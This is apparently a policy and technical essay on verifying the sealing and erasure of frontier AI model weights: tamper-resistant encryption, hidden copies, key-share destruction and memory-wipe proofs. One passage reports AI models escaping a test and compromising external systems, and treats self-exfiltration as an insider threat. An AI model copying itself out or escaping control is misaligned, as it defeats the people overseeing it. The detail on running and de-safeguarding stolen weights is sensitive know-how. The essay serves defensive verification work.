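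The encrypting machine poses a different danger, because it briefly holds both the weights and the file key. Neither the developer nor its rival would trust the other's machine to do this work. The United States had a similar problem in 1978. According to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998), it was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them.

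Equipment at each silo would report whether the silo held a missile. The Soviets wanted every report to carry a digital signature that they could check and the Americans could not forge, so they would supply the signing device. Simmons realised that the signatures could carry a secret message, because some signature methods allow many valid signatures for the same report. A device that can choose among 1,024 signatures can convey ten bits, enough to identify one silo among 1,000. The Soviets could have learned where the missiles were, and the Americans would have seen only truthful reports with valid signatures. The United States never put the scheme into use.

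Any random choice inside a rival's device could hide a message in this way. When the sealing machine wraps a file key with ElGamal encryption, it picks a random number r. If the machine's maker can predict r, the maker can compute y^r from the joint public key y and unwrap the file key without any key shares. The published numbers would look random, and the custodians could decrypt the file normally, so nothing would seem wrong. The machine also uses a second random number to prove that it knows r, and a maker who could predict that number could work out r.

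### A file key from everyone's random numbers

Cankaya and colleagues faced this problem with data-centre traffic, where random-looking fields in network messages could carry secrets. In their solution, each side picks a number and publishes a hash of it. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them with XOR, which writes a 1 in each binary position where the two numbers differ. Neither side can steer the result, because each committed to its number before seeing the other's.

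If the parties to a sealing revealed their numbers, everyone could work out the file key. Each party could instead give its number privately to the sealing machine and publish only the number's hash. If three parties contributed 1011, 0110 and 1110, the result would be 0011. Someone who knew the first two numbers but not the third would find all 16 possible results equally likely. One party that chooses its number at random and keeps it secret therefore protects the key from all the others. Each party should destroy its number afterwards, but it is enough for one of them to do so.

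The parties also need to know that the machine used their numbers. They could check this with cut-and-choose, an established technique in which they make many items and inspect all but one.

1. Each party gives the machine 100 random numbers and publishes a hash of each.
2. The machine combines everyone's first numbers, then everyone's second numbers, and so on, to get 100 seeds. From each seed it calculates a file key, r and any other random values by a fixed formula. It publishes the 100 wrapped keys with their proofs.
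3. The parties choose one of the 100 by a public coin flip and reveal their numbers for the other 99.
4. Anyone can repeat the calculations for those 99 and check that every bit matches.
5. The machine seals the model with the one remaining key.

The machine makes no random choices of its own, so it can't hide a message in them. If its maker had rigged it to falsify one of the 100 keys, the parties would have a 1% chance of picking that key. With 10,000 keys the chance would be one in 10,000, and the published data would still fit easily on an ordinary disk.

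The parties must also check that the machine encrypted the weights correctly. To do this, a second machine built by a rival encrypts the same weights with the same file key and settings, and the two ciphertexts must be identical. Harack and colleagues raise a similar idea for monitoring data centres, in which independently designed devices from each side, and perhaps a third from a neutral party, should produce the same hashes, and any difference would raise an alarm. The drawback for sealing is that the second machine would also hold the weights and the key, so they could leak from it too.

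The machines could instead add separate layers of encryption. Harack and colleagues describe a gateway that encrypts everything leaving a data centre with keys from both sides, so that neither can read it alone. To seal a model, the developer's machine could encrypt the weights, and the rival's machine could then encrypt the result with a second key. Both keys would then be encrypted under the joint key. The rival's machine would never see readable weights, and a leak from either machine would reveal only one key. But the developer's machine could pass worthless data to the rival's machine, so inspectors would need to decrypt a random sample of blocks in the trusted cluster and compare them with the file they had tested.

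### Chips that both sides can inspect

A machine that calculates everything correctly could still contain a hidden transmitter or keep a secret copy of the key. Harack and colleagues know of no way to inspect a finished advanced chip without destroying it, because such a chip has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers. No one can prove that two chips are identical either, so taking one apart does not show that the next is safe. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that concluded that no single check on a chip's design or manufacture is enough against a highly capable opponent. Saboteurs can even alter the chemical impurities that make transistors work.

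Encrypting a model takes far less computing power than running it, so the parties could use simple chips with larger components, which inspectors can reliably image. If such a chip encrypted 10 megabytes per second, it would need about 28 hours for a 1 TB file, and ten working in parallel would need less than three. The parties could therefore test the model on modern chips that never receive the file key, and encrypt it on slow ones that both sides have inspected. They would still have to shield the room and its power supply because, as Harack and colleagues note, detailed power readings can leak data from a chip even when it protects its memory. Nobody should see the key on a screen either, because a person could memorise it. A 256-bit key can be written as 24 common words, as cryptocurrency users routinely do.

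A trusted execution environment would avoid the need for special machines. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains how such an environment proves what software it is running. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. Each party supplies a new random number for the report so that nobody can reuse an old one. The chip then signs the report, which contains hashes of all the software it has loaded, and each party checks the signature and compares the hashes with those it expects.

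The parties don't have to trust each other's checks, but they all have to trust the manufacturer, which could sign false reports if it had secretly kept a chip's numbers. Chinese inspectors would have little reason to trust an American chip, or American inspectors a Chinese one. Such hardware also has a poor security record. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student with a laptop who broke an Intel security module in 2020 despite its high certification, and Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these technologies. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) considers the technology probably good enough for commercial models, but points out that its makers did not design it to withstand attacks by great powers.

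Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle remove the need to trust any chip. A developer would prove mathematically that the ciphertext contains the file the developer committed to, and that this file gives the expected answers. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) identifies cost as the main obstacle, and Harack and colleagues consider such proofs impractical at scale.

### Which parts exist today

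Hash functions, ciphers and coin-flip protocols are well established. Private testing exists on a small scale. Harack describes a demonstration in which OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic used jointly inspected code to process private data from several organisations. Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips support trusted execution, but none of the four AI vendors covered by *Beyond Training* (2026) offered it through their APIs.

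The equipment for a sealing between rivals exists only as designs. Baker and colleagues say trusted clusters still need to be built. Cankaya and colleagues say their design needs practical testing, and expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. Their device would monitor network traffic, so a sealing machine would need its own design and tests. Harack and colleagues know of no system that keeps a computation secret while letting its owner later prove exactly what it did. They also say a neutral data centre faces security problems with no publicly known robust solution.

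Negotiators would need to commission this equipment long before the first sealing. Engineers began developing the inspection technology for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles years before the United States and the Soviet Union signed it.

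## Unencrypted copies made before sealing

Encryption protects only the copy of the weights that passes through the sealing equipment. Suppose the parties build this equipment, the inspectors test the right file, the machine encrypts it correctly, and everyone watches the machine's memory chips burn. If an engineer copied the readable weights to a portable drive a month earlier, that drive still holds the whole model.

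No proof about the ciphertext can show that a plaintext copy doesn't exist somewhere else. Everything the parties publish about a sealing, including the hashes, the encrypted weights and the wrapped file key, depends on the weights, the keys and what the machine did. It would be the same, bit for bit, whether or not the engineer had a drive at home. Since the evidence E is equally likely either way, it cannot change the odds:

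P(hidden copy | E) = P(hidden copy)

An inspector who thought there was a 30% chance of a hidden copy before the sealing should still think so afterwards. The developer's cooperation is little reassurance, because a developer that has kept a copy gives up less by sealing the model than one that has not.

Evidence that the custodians destroyed their key shares also doesn't rule out an unencrypted copy made before sealing. If all seven destroy their shares, nobody can open the sealed file again, and whoever has the drive with the unencrypted copy becomes the only party with the model.

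The same problem is the reason for NIST's rule against relying on cryptographic erasure for devices that may have held readable data. An owner can clear those devices first, but the July 2025 draft assumes that an organisation knows where its sensitive information is, and warns that one that doesn't will probably lose control of some of the media holding it. For a frontier model, most of the work is listing every place the weights are held.

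### Where readable copies come from

| Source | Why the copies exist | Why a search could miss them |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Training software saves the model regularly in case of a crash | A late checkpoint is nearly as good as the finished model but has a different hash |
| Serving clusters | Each group of chips needs its own copy to answer users | Servers may keep the file on local disks |
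| Backups | Staff protect the weights against fire and mistakes | Old tapes and drives may be off the premises |
| Cloud replicas | Storage software duplicates files automatically | The developer may not know which disks hold them |
| Compressed versions | Smaller files are cheaper to run | They have different names, sizes and hashes |
| Partners | Cloud companies and some customers run the model on their own machines | The developer's records do not cover those machines |
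| Thieves | The model is valuable | Copying a file leaves the original in place |

A three-month training run that kept one checkpoint a day would leave about 90 versions of the model, and the last few would be almost as capable as the final one. If a developer then used 100,000 chips to serve the model and each copy occupied 16 of them, 6,250 copies would be running at once. Turning off the power erases the copies in the chips' working memory but leaves those on the servers' disks intact.

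RAND (2024), an American research organisation, counted one clear and one arguable case of a leading model leaking irretrievably. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a file-sharing network. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed version. In both cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders, so clearing its own disks would not have prevented the leak.

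Researchers at AI labs sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops, though this will probably become less common, according to *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI.

How many people could take a copy depends on whom one counts. Few may have permission to read the weights, but administrators who control the storage and technicians who can reach the machines might also get at them, and some of those people work for other companies. Suppose that 500 people have access and that each has a 0.1% chance of keeping a copy, whether out of greed, patriotism or carelessness. The chance that at least one of them does so is

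1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%

With five such developers, the chance of at least one hidden copy rises to 92%. For a single developer to have only a 1% chance of a hidden copy, each person's chance of making one would have to be about one in 50,000. Nobody has measured the real rate, and people who work together do not act independently, as the calculation assumes. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a government orders a developer to keep a copy.

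*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two break-ins at Fireworks, which provides AI infrastructure to more than 10,000 customers. In the second, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines, used it to reach those machines the next day, and took internal data, datasets and other AI-related data. A developer could lose a model in the same way even if its own offices were perfectly secure.

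In April 2026 an unauthorised third party reportedly got access to Mythos, a restricted model that Anthropic had described as too dangerous to release, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*. This is weaker evidence than the LLaMA leak, because being able to send a model questions is very different from having its weights. Insiders are also a concern. US prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. This allegation concerns conversations about technology, not files.

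A model might make the copy itself. This is plausible, since two OpenAI models escaped a test and compromised systems at Hugging Face. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) counts an AI that tries to smuggle itself out as a distinct kind of insider threat. It is a first draft of security rules meant to withstand the most capable state attackers, and it leaves specific defences against misaligned models to later versions.

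### Smallpox in a storage room

Even an honest government can lose track of what it has. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and by the mid-1980s only two laboratories were supposed to hold the virus, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. In 2014, staff clearing out a cold-storage room at the US National Institutes of Health found six vials labelled as smallpox, probably from the 1950s. Tests found live virus in two of them.

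Nobody is known to have hidden the smallpox vials. The room belonged to a laboratory that NIH had transferred to the Food and Drug Administration in 1972. For three decades, the official position was that the United States kept smallpox only at a laboratory in Atlanta, and officials who repeated this in good faith were wrong.

AI companies also reorganise, change buildings and lose the staff who remember where things are. A drive in a drawer is easier to overlook than a box of viruses, and it doesn't need a freezer. But a forgotten drive may fail and be unreadable after ten or twenty years. Backup tape can last longer.

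The people who found the vials reported them, and federal health officials took them away. An agreement on AI should make reporting easy by letting a developer hand in a forgotten copy without penalty. If reporting led to punishment, a manager who found a copy would be tempted to hide it. The protection would have to end once inspectors started asking about the copy, because otherwise a cheat who was about to be caught could claim to have just found it.

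### What a hidden copy is worth

MIRI's draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website requires monitoring for any cluster of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s. The largest unmonitored cluster would therefore have 16 H100s, although another clause exempts only clusters below 16. Each H100 has 80 GB of memory, so 16 hold 1,280 GB, enough for a 1 TB model. According to the draft, they cost about $500,000 in 2025, which is a lot for one disgruntled engineer but trivial for a government or a criminal group.

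Those sixteen chips could not have trained the model. Together they perform at most about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, and at 40% of that rate, a training run of 10^25 operations would take 50 years. But someone with a hidden copy can start using the model on them as soon as the file has loaded.

They could get a fair amount of work out of it. The chips may have to read the entire model from memory to produce each token, and sixteen H100s can read about 54 TB per second, enough to read a 1 TB model 54 times. Suppose the spare memory holds 50 conversations, which the chips advance together, and delays halve the speed. Each conversation would then progress at 27 tokens per second, and the cluster would produce about 117 million tokens a day, or nearly 90 million words. This is roughly fifty AI agents working around the clock, far too few to replace a public service but enough for a hacking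 campaign or a weapons project.

The owner of a hidden copy could also remove the model's safeguards. Developers train models to follow written rules of behaviour, and an agreement could add rules against helping anyone to violate the agreement. MIRI's *Summary* of research on verification points out that no existing defence stops a determined attacker who has the weights from getting round such rules. Retraining a model to remove its safeguards takes little computing power. In about 18 days, the sixteen chips could perform 10^22 operations, the threshold below which the draft treaty requires no report.

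The limit of sixteen is also looser than it looks, because the draft measures chips by arithmetic speed and ignores memory. Nvidia's H200 is about as fast as the H100 but has 141 GB of memory. Sixteen H200s would hold 2,256 GB, enough to run the same trillion-weight model at two bytes per weight. Compressed to half a byte per weight, the model would fit in a single server with eight H100s. An owner willing to accept slow output might not need AI chips. An ordinary server with 1.5 TB of memory that reads half a terabyte per second could produce one token every two seconds, and would be faster with a model that uses only part of its weights for each token.

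### Measures that help only future models

Several proposals would prevent plaintext copies from being made. They do nothing about copies that already exist, and if an agreement banned new training above its limit, there would be few later models for them to protect. They would be most useful if developers adopted them now, so that any model an agreement later requires them to seal has never had a plaintext copy.

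The most direct measure is to encrypt every checkpoint before it is written to disk, so that readable weights exist only in the training chips' working memory. At the end of training, inspectors would have to account for a few keys instead of many terabytes, and the model could meet NIST's condition that all the data was encrypted before it was stored. Inspectors would still need evidence that the software had never written unencrypted weights to storage.

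Training software needs to read its own checkpoints to restart after a failure, and large clusters fail often. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training a Llama 3 model, about one every three hours. Five governments can't approve restarts that often, so a hardware module at the site would have to hold a working key during training, and the parties would switch to the joint key at the end. Anyone who extracted the working key during training could read every checkpoint it protected, even after the switch.

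Inspections would also be easier if readable weights had only ever been in one building. Thiergart and colleagues propose "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a computer network that hold the weights and run only approved code. They would keep each enclave within a single facility and require encrypted drives for any large transfer. They list as an open problem that this may make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise suggest keeping weights inside a data centre with strong security and monitoring that data centre closely. MIRI considers it feasible, though hard, to monitor every copy of a model if a small number of data centres can keep the weights safe from theft.

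The draft standard requires at least two authorised people to be present in such a facility, so nobody could be alone with the equipment. If the 500 people worked in 250 fixed pairs and copying the weights took both members, the chance of a hidden copy would fall from the earlier estimate of 39% to about 0.025%. NIST advises organisations to consider rotating such duties to make collusion harder. There is a 9% chance that the 500 include at least two people willing to make a copy, and rotation might eventually put them on the same shift, but each would still have to learn that the other was willing.

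Limits on outgoing data are an attractive addition because they work regardless of how an attacker got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over the network. With a cap of 10 GB a day, a 1 TB model would take at least 100 days to smuggle out. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines how a thief could shorten this by compressing the weights. At half a byte per weight, a trillion-weight model would be 500 GB and take 50 days.

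A cap on outgoing network traffic can provide evidence about whether the weights were copied before sealing, which sealing itself cannot. If a trustworthy meter had recorded all outgoing traffic since the first day of training, and the total was smaller than any usable version of the model, no complete copy could have left through the network. The meter would not detect a copy carried out on a drive, so guards would still have to search everyone who left.

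For a popular service, however, the legitimate traffic is too large. A trillion tokens a day at about four bytes each come to 4 TB, four times the size of the model. Thiergart and colleagues recognise that their cap works only if the weights are much larger than the necessary output. They mainly have in mind a company that uses its best model internally for AI research. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests two ways to lower the traffic. The service could compress its text, which compresses far better than weights do, or it could have the strongest model answer only very short questions from a weaker one, which would then write the full reply. Anthropic already limits outgoing data, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which also recommends letting a message leave a server only if it answers an incoming request, so that a thief would need help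 from outside.

The developer can also encrypt the weights so that only chips on an approved list can decrypt them, each using a secret key that the manufacturer burned into it. The chips encrypt anything they pass back to the rest of the computer. Someone who copied the file from a disk would get only ciphertext, and would also have to steal or break into one of the chips to read the weights.

Current chips fall short of this. Thiergart and colleagues report that memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on a secure area in the server's main processor. Commercial makers don't claim to protect their chips against physical attack. An attacker might also leak the weights by combining operations that are each permitted. Ascend-CC, a research design, addresses some of these problems by not relying on the main processor for security and by having the AI chip check the order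 of its tasks. The lack of protection against physical attack matters more under an arms agreement than it would to an ordinary company, because the party most likely to cheat is the chips' owner, who has plenty of time to take them apart. When the model was sealed, inspectors would also have to clear the weights and keys from every chip on the list, and they would need a way to prove that each chip was empty.

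Security chiefs and engineers from leading AI companies contributed to the draft standard, which aims to make this level of protection possible by 2028 or 2029. Hardware makers need years to add such features, so a developer would have to decide on them well before an agreement takes effect. The draft also lets a company's own chief security officer approve its facilities. That is reasonable for preventing theft, but a rival state that suspected the company itself would want its own people to check the meters, the chips and the exits.

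### Finding copies that already exist

For existing models, people are the best source of evidence about unencrypted copies. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways of checking an AI agreement, three of which are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary espionage. These three don't depend on new technology, but their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

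If 20 people know about a hidden copy and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 88%. If only two people know, the chance is 19%. An engineer who takes a drive home alone may have nobody who could report it. But a company or government that wants to use the copy needs technicians to run it and people to read its answers, so more people learn about it as use grows. Whistleblowers are therefore more likely to expose a secret programme than to expose a lone thief or a forgotten drive.

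A developer could help identify who leaked a copy by watermarking the weights, making tiny changes that differ for each partner. Mistral's chief executive said the company's leaked model was watermarked. Watermarking works only for copies made after the developer starts using it, and a developer that wanted to keep a secret copy would leave that copy unmarked.

Inspectors can also monitor the chips. The owner of a hidden copy would have to disguise the work as something permitted to use it in a monitored data centre. But Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that use thousands of chips for months, and a cluster of sixteen is far below that scale. Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, and think it may be necessary to monitor even fairly small sites. One of the measures they find most promising would restrict data flow between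 groups of, say, 128 chips. This would hamper large training runs but let each group run a model efficiently, so it would not stop anyone from using a hidden copy.

Lowering the limit from sixteen chips to four would make secret use slower and more awkward. It would also bring many universities and small companies under inspection. Chips sold before the agreement would be hard to find, and ordinary servers would remain outside the system.

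### What sealing still removes

Defenders of sealing can reply that most of a model's power comes from using it openly and at scale. A developer that had been running 6,250 copies could, at worst, run one or two in secret. It could not sell access, train the model further on a large cluster or use thousands of agents to design a successor. Its lawyers, investors and employees would have reasons to avoid a crime. If the main fear is that a company will automate AI research or that AI will transform an economy too quickly, sealing addresses much of it even if some copies survive.

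This is a good argument about models whose danger grows with the number of copies in use, but a much weaker one if a few runs are enough to do the damage. Fifty agents could plan a cyberattack or help to design a pathogen, and a model trying to escape human control would need only one careless owner. A thief could also publish the file. RAND notes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once its weights are public, and that would apply to the copy the custodians had locked away.

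Sealing a model can make a hidden copy more valuable. While everyone has a model that is good at finding software flaws, defenders can use it to fix flaws in their systems before attackers exploit them. If the honest parties seal the model, a party that secretly kept a copy has an advantage over them. That party might save the copy for a crisis, since every use risks exposing it. The custodians could reduce this advantage by letting defenders query the sealed model under supervision.

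How long a hidden copy remains an advantage depends on whether the agreement also stops research into better methods. If that research continues at its historical pace, lawful models could catch up within a few years, but if the agreement stops it, the copy could remain the most capable model for much longer. A stricter agreement therefore gives its members more reason to hide a copy, so it needs better informants and closer monitoring of small clusters.

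## Evidence that key shares and memories were wiped

Suppose the developer kept no hidden copy, so the sealed file is the only remaining copy of the model. The parties decide that the model should not exist. All seven custodians then say they have destroyed their key shares, but each would like proof that the other six did.

Erasing a device, handing it over or inspecting it can't prove that no copy of a key share survives elsewhere, because a key share is ordinary data. A custodian that copied its share last year can still run the erase command, hand over the device and let inspectors read every byte, and they would see exactly what an honest custodian would have shown them. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, compare encryption to locking a document in a safe. Returning the safe unopened gives up the document, but someone who returns an encrypted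 file may have kept an equally good copy. Bartusek and Raizes (2024), in *Secret Sharing with Certified Deletion*, point out that the same is true of shares, and that the owner of a secret can't even detect that somebody has collected enough of them. Harack and colleagues list the difficulty of proving negative claims among the general challenges of verifying AI agreements.

A hidden share is also much harder to find than a hidden model, because it is only 64 hexadecimal characters long and fits on a business card. But one share is useless by itself, so hidden shares are a more manageable problem than hidden weights.

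### How many custodians have to be honest

Erasing the model takes only n − t + 1 true destructions, so the other custodians can fake theirs without saving it. If each custodian truly destroys its share with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of erasure is the chance of at least that many true destructions:

P(erased) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = n − t + 1 to n

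Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k custodians out of n. Suppose each of five custodians independently has a 50% chance of cheating by keeping their share. If opening the model takes all five shares, it stays recoverable only if all five cheat, so the chance of erasure is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. If any three shares are enough, it stays recoverable when at least three cheat, and the chance of erasure falls to 50%.

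| Quorum | True destructions needed | Each honest with probability 20% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 0.7% | 19% | 92% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 6% | 50% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 26% | 81% | 99.95% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 67% | 97% | 99.999% |

A high quorum compensates for a lot of distrust, but it increases the risk that the parties accidentally lose the model while they still want it.

A custodian also knows more than an outsider, because it knows what it did with its own share. Under a five-of-five rule, a custodian that destroyed its share can be sure, without evidence from the others, that nobody will open the file, provided that nobody had already copied the share. Under a three-of-five rule, at least two of the other four must also have destroyed theirs, which has a 69% chance if each independently had a 50% chance of doing so.

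If the key is the sum of two halves held by rival blocs, each bloc can erase the model by destroying its half, and needs to trust only its own members to do so. This is a strong reason to split the key between rivals. Countries without a share would still have to trust someone else's claim that the model was erased.

### Custodians that cheat together

These odds are too high if custodians decide together. Suppose three of the five act as one group, either all keeping their shares or all destroying them, and the other two act as a second group. If each group independently has a 50% chance of destroying its shares, the chance of erasure under the five-of-five rule falls from 97% to 75%. If all five act as one group, it falls to 50%.

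Custodians could also fail together without conspiring, for example if they had all bought modules with the same hidden backup function. Suspicion could spread too, because a government that hears its rivals are keeping their shares has more reason to keep its own.

Keeping a share takes almost no money or effort. The share may become valuable if other custodians also kept theirs, or if the government holding it later steals enough of the others. A government might also fear being the only one to have honoured the agreement. A purely selfish custodian that might one day want the model does better by keeping its share, unless someone is likely to discover the copy.

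A custodian that fears the model has an incentive to destroy its share, because a thief, a rival or a later government of its own could use any share it kept. The parties' incentives therefore depend largely on why they are erasing the model. Most of them may want it gone if it has just caused a disaster, but if they are erasing it because the agreement's schedule requires it, each may suspect the others of wanting to recover it.

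### Sworn statements

American regulators already order companies to delete AI models, and rely mainly on the companies' word that they have done so. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, first issued such an order in 2019. It told Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, to delete any algorithms that originated even partly from data it had improperly collected from Facebook users, according to the law firm Mintz.

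In January 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had built facial-recognition technology with its users' pictures. The company had to destroy the models as well as the data, and swear in writing, under penalty of perjury, that it had done so. FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra called this "an important course correction", since the commissioners had previously voted to let some violators keep such algorithms (quoted in Gesser, Rubin and Gressel). Mintz (2024) reports that a proposed settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid went further and covered "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part" from its customers' images. Regulators and litigants have since sought to have models destroyed for other kinds of wrongdoing too, according to *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*.

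The Cambridge Analytica case also shows that a certificate can't prove data was deleted. Facebook asked the company to certify that it had deleted the data, and accepted its assurance. Years later, in March 2018, Facebook said it had received reports that some of the data still existed, which Cambridge Analytica denied.

A sworn statement is useful because lying in it is risky. A court can question an American company's staff, and the person who signs can go to prison for lying. No court has that power over a government that holds a key share. A government's statement still has some value if the technicians who carried out the destruction must sign it by name, because an official who orders a false statement then needs several people to lie, and any of them might refuse or talk later.

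### Destroying the hardware before witnesses

The custodians could keep each share in a hardware security module, like those that guard the internet's root key. If the share has never left the module, melting the module destroys the only copy. Modules can take part in distributed key generation themselves, so no person ever needs to see a share. At the end, the custodian and its witnesses would go through four steps:

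1. The witnesses have the module partially decrypt a random test message, as in a yearly exercise, to show that it still has its share.
2. The custodian runs the module's erase command.
3. The witnesses repeat the test, and the module should fail it.
4. They open the module, remove the memory chips and melt them.

Without the first step, a custodian could melt an empty box. Even with that step, the custodian could melt a box with a hidden radio that relays the test message to the real module in another building, so the test has to take place in a shielded room.

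The third step adds little, since a rigged module can keep its share and still behave as if the share were gone. The fourth ensures that the module will never decrypt anything again, but not that it held the only copy of the share. Many commercial modules can export an encrypted backup in case the device breaks. The custodians would need modules without this function, and inspectors would have to check them before key generation. Afterwards, tamper-evident seals and regular visits would have to show that nobody had swapped or opened the modules.

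Well-made modules also erase their keys when they detect tampering, and some can do so with the power off. This helps against thieves, but a government that designed its own module could leave itself a way to bypass this protection. A partial decryption takes very little computation, so the parties could build the modules from simple chips with components large enough to inspect, as they might for the sealing machine. Each side could then take apart a random sample of the modules and use the rest.

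A destruction ceremony is the best available evidence that a key share was wiped, but it depends on inspection from the day the share is created. If a custodian has kept its share on an office computer for five years, a ceremony at the end is no stronger evidence than the custodian's own assurance.

### Filling a memory with random numbers

The machines that handle readable weights are too expensive to melt after every sealing, which may leave dozens of AI servers to clear. Inspectors could instead use a proof of secure erasure, in which a device shows that its memory is full of data the inspectors chose and therefore has no room for anything else.

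Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed proofs of memory erasure in 2010 for removing malicious software from small, cheap devices. In the simplest version, according to *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019), the inspector sends a random number as large as the device's writable memory and asks for it back. In Perito and Tsudik's protocol, the device sends a much shorter reply, a checksum of the whole number keyed with the last part to arrive. The device can't start the calculation until it has the key, so it has to store everything it receives. If it set aside 32 bytes for a secret, it would be missing 256 random bits and would have to guess them.

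Sending a number as large as the memory is slow when the memory is large. Later protocols instead send a short seed, from which the device calculates the data that fills its memory. The inspector then asks for values from random places in the memory and allows too little time for the device to recalculate them. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua's *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) compares seven protocols on three small devices. The protocols were practical, though slow devices needed several seconds, and no protocol was best in every setting.

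A device can cheat if it can reach another computer with spare memory, which can store the random data and supply the answers. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) write in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* that this trivially defeats the usual protocols, and they offer three that use tight time limits to prevent it. But these three don't guarantee that all the memory was erased. In an example from Gil-Pons and colleagues, a device with 8 KB of memory and a one-in-a-thousand chance of cheating successfully can prove only that it erased 90%. The remaining 800 bytes or so could hold about 25 key shares. Inspectors who control the room can cut the device off from outside help, so they can use the older protocols that cover the whole memory.

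*Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, reports that the engineering firm Amodo Design has tried this on larger machines. On a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer, the test program wiped more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of working memory and all of an attached drive. The firm estimates from tests with Nvidia H200 chips that one tray of the newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes without its disks. With 15 TB of disks, it could take more than 24 hours because the disks write slowly. All connected memory has to be full at the same time, or the owner could move the secret data from one part to another during the test.

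Samdorey expects that less than 1 GiB of a system will have to remain unwiped, mostly for drivers and the operating system. That is about a thousandth of the space a 1 TB model needs, so wiping the rest would be good evidence that the server no longer holds the weights. It would be weaker evidence that the key shares are gone, because 1 GiB can hold 33 million of them.

Random checks have the same weakness. If a server kept a tenth of its memory for weights, 100 checks would detect this with probability 1 − 0.9^100, or 99.997%. If it kept one 32-byte share among 130 GiB of random filling, the same checks would have about a one in 44 million chance of finding it. Inspectors should therefore use these proofs to clear weights from expensive servers, and make sure that keys exist only on small devices that they can fill completely or destroy. Even a complete proof covers only the memory that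 inspectors know about, so it could miss a copy on a hidden chip or in another room.

### Traces left in memory chips

Proofs of secure erasure also aren't designed to rule out forensic recovery. Gil-Pons and colleagues distinguish them from permanent destruction, after which nobody can recover the old data even by examining the chip. An erased device may still hold traces of old data, known as data remanence, that a laboratory can read but the device itself cannot.

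Ordinary working memory loses its contents without power, but not immediately. In 2008, researchers at Princeton University and elsewhere recovered encryption keys from a computer's memory chips after cooling them with an upturned can of compressed air and cutting the power. At about −50°C, the chips lost less than 1% of their bits in ten minutes. Inspectors who wipe a sealing machine should therefore keep everyone away from its memory until well after they have switched it off and let it warm up.

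A value that stays in the same memory cells for years can also leave a faint lasting imprint. This could matter for a key share, which may sit unchanged for a decade. A module can reduce the risk by regularly moving the share or by storing it with every bit flipped half of the time. Refreshing the shares also helps because it changes the stored values.

Wiping is harder to verify on flash memory because overwriting it can leave old data behind. *Security of IoT Device* (2022) describes reading every physical block as the most reliable check, but too slow and expensive for ordinary use. The cost would be reasonable for a module with a few megabytes of memory. Inspectors can skip this check if they plan to melt the chips.

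### Quantum key shares

Quantum physics offers a way around the copying problem because, in general, nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. Broadbent and Islam used this to design an encryption method that lets the recipient prove it has given up any chance of reading the message.

A sender can prepare a particle of light, or photon, to carry a bit in either of two ways. A recipient who measures the photon in the matching way gets the bit, but measuring it in the other way gives a random result and destroys the bit. The sender prepares many photons carrying random bits, choosing the way at random for each, and keeps the choices secret. The bits prepared in the first way hide the message, and the rest serve as traps.

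To read the message, the recipient must learn from the sender which photons hide it and measure those in the first way. To delete the message, the recipient measures every photon in the second way and sends back the results as proof. This destroys the bits that hid the message and gives the right answer for every trap, which the sender can check. A recipient who cheated by measuring every photon in the first way would have to guess the answers for the traps. With 20 traps, the chance of guessing them all correctly is about one in a million, and in practice there would be many more traps. The sender must keep secret which photons are traps and which hide the message until the proof arrives, because a recipient who already knew could read the message and still produce a convincing proof.

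Bartusek and Raizes extended the idea to secrets that a quorum of shares can reconstruct. In one of their schemes, an attacker may keep stealing shares from new custodians for years, and may delete some of them when asked. The secret stays safe as long as the attacker never holds a quorum of shares that it has not provably deleted. This would stop an intelligence service that steals one share at a time. But the scheme needs a dealer to create the shares and check the proofs of deletion, and rival states would not accept such a dealer.

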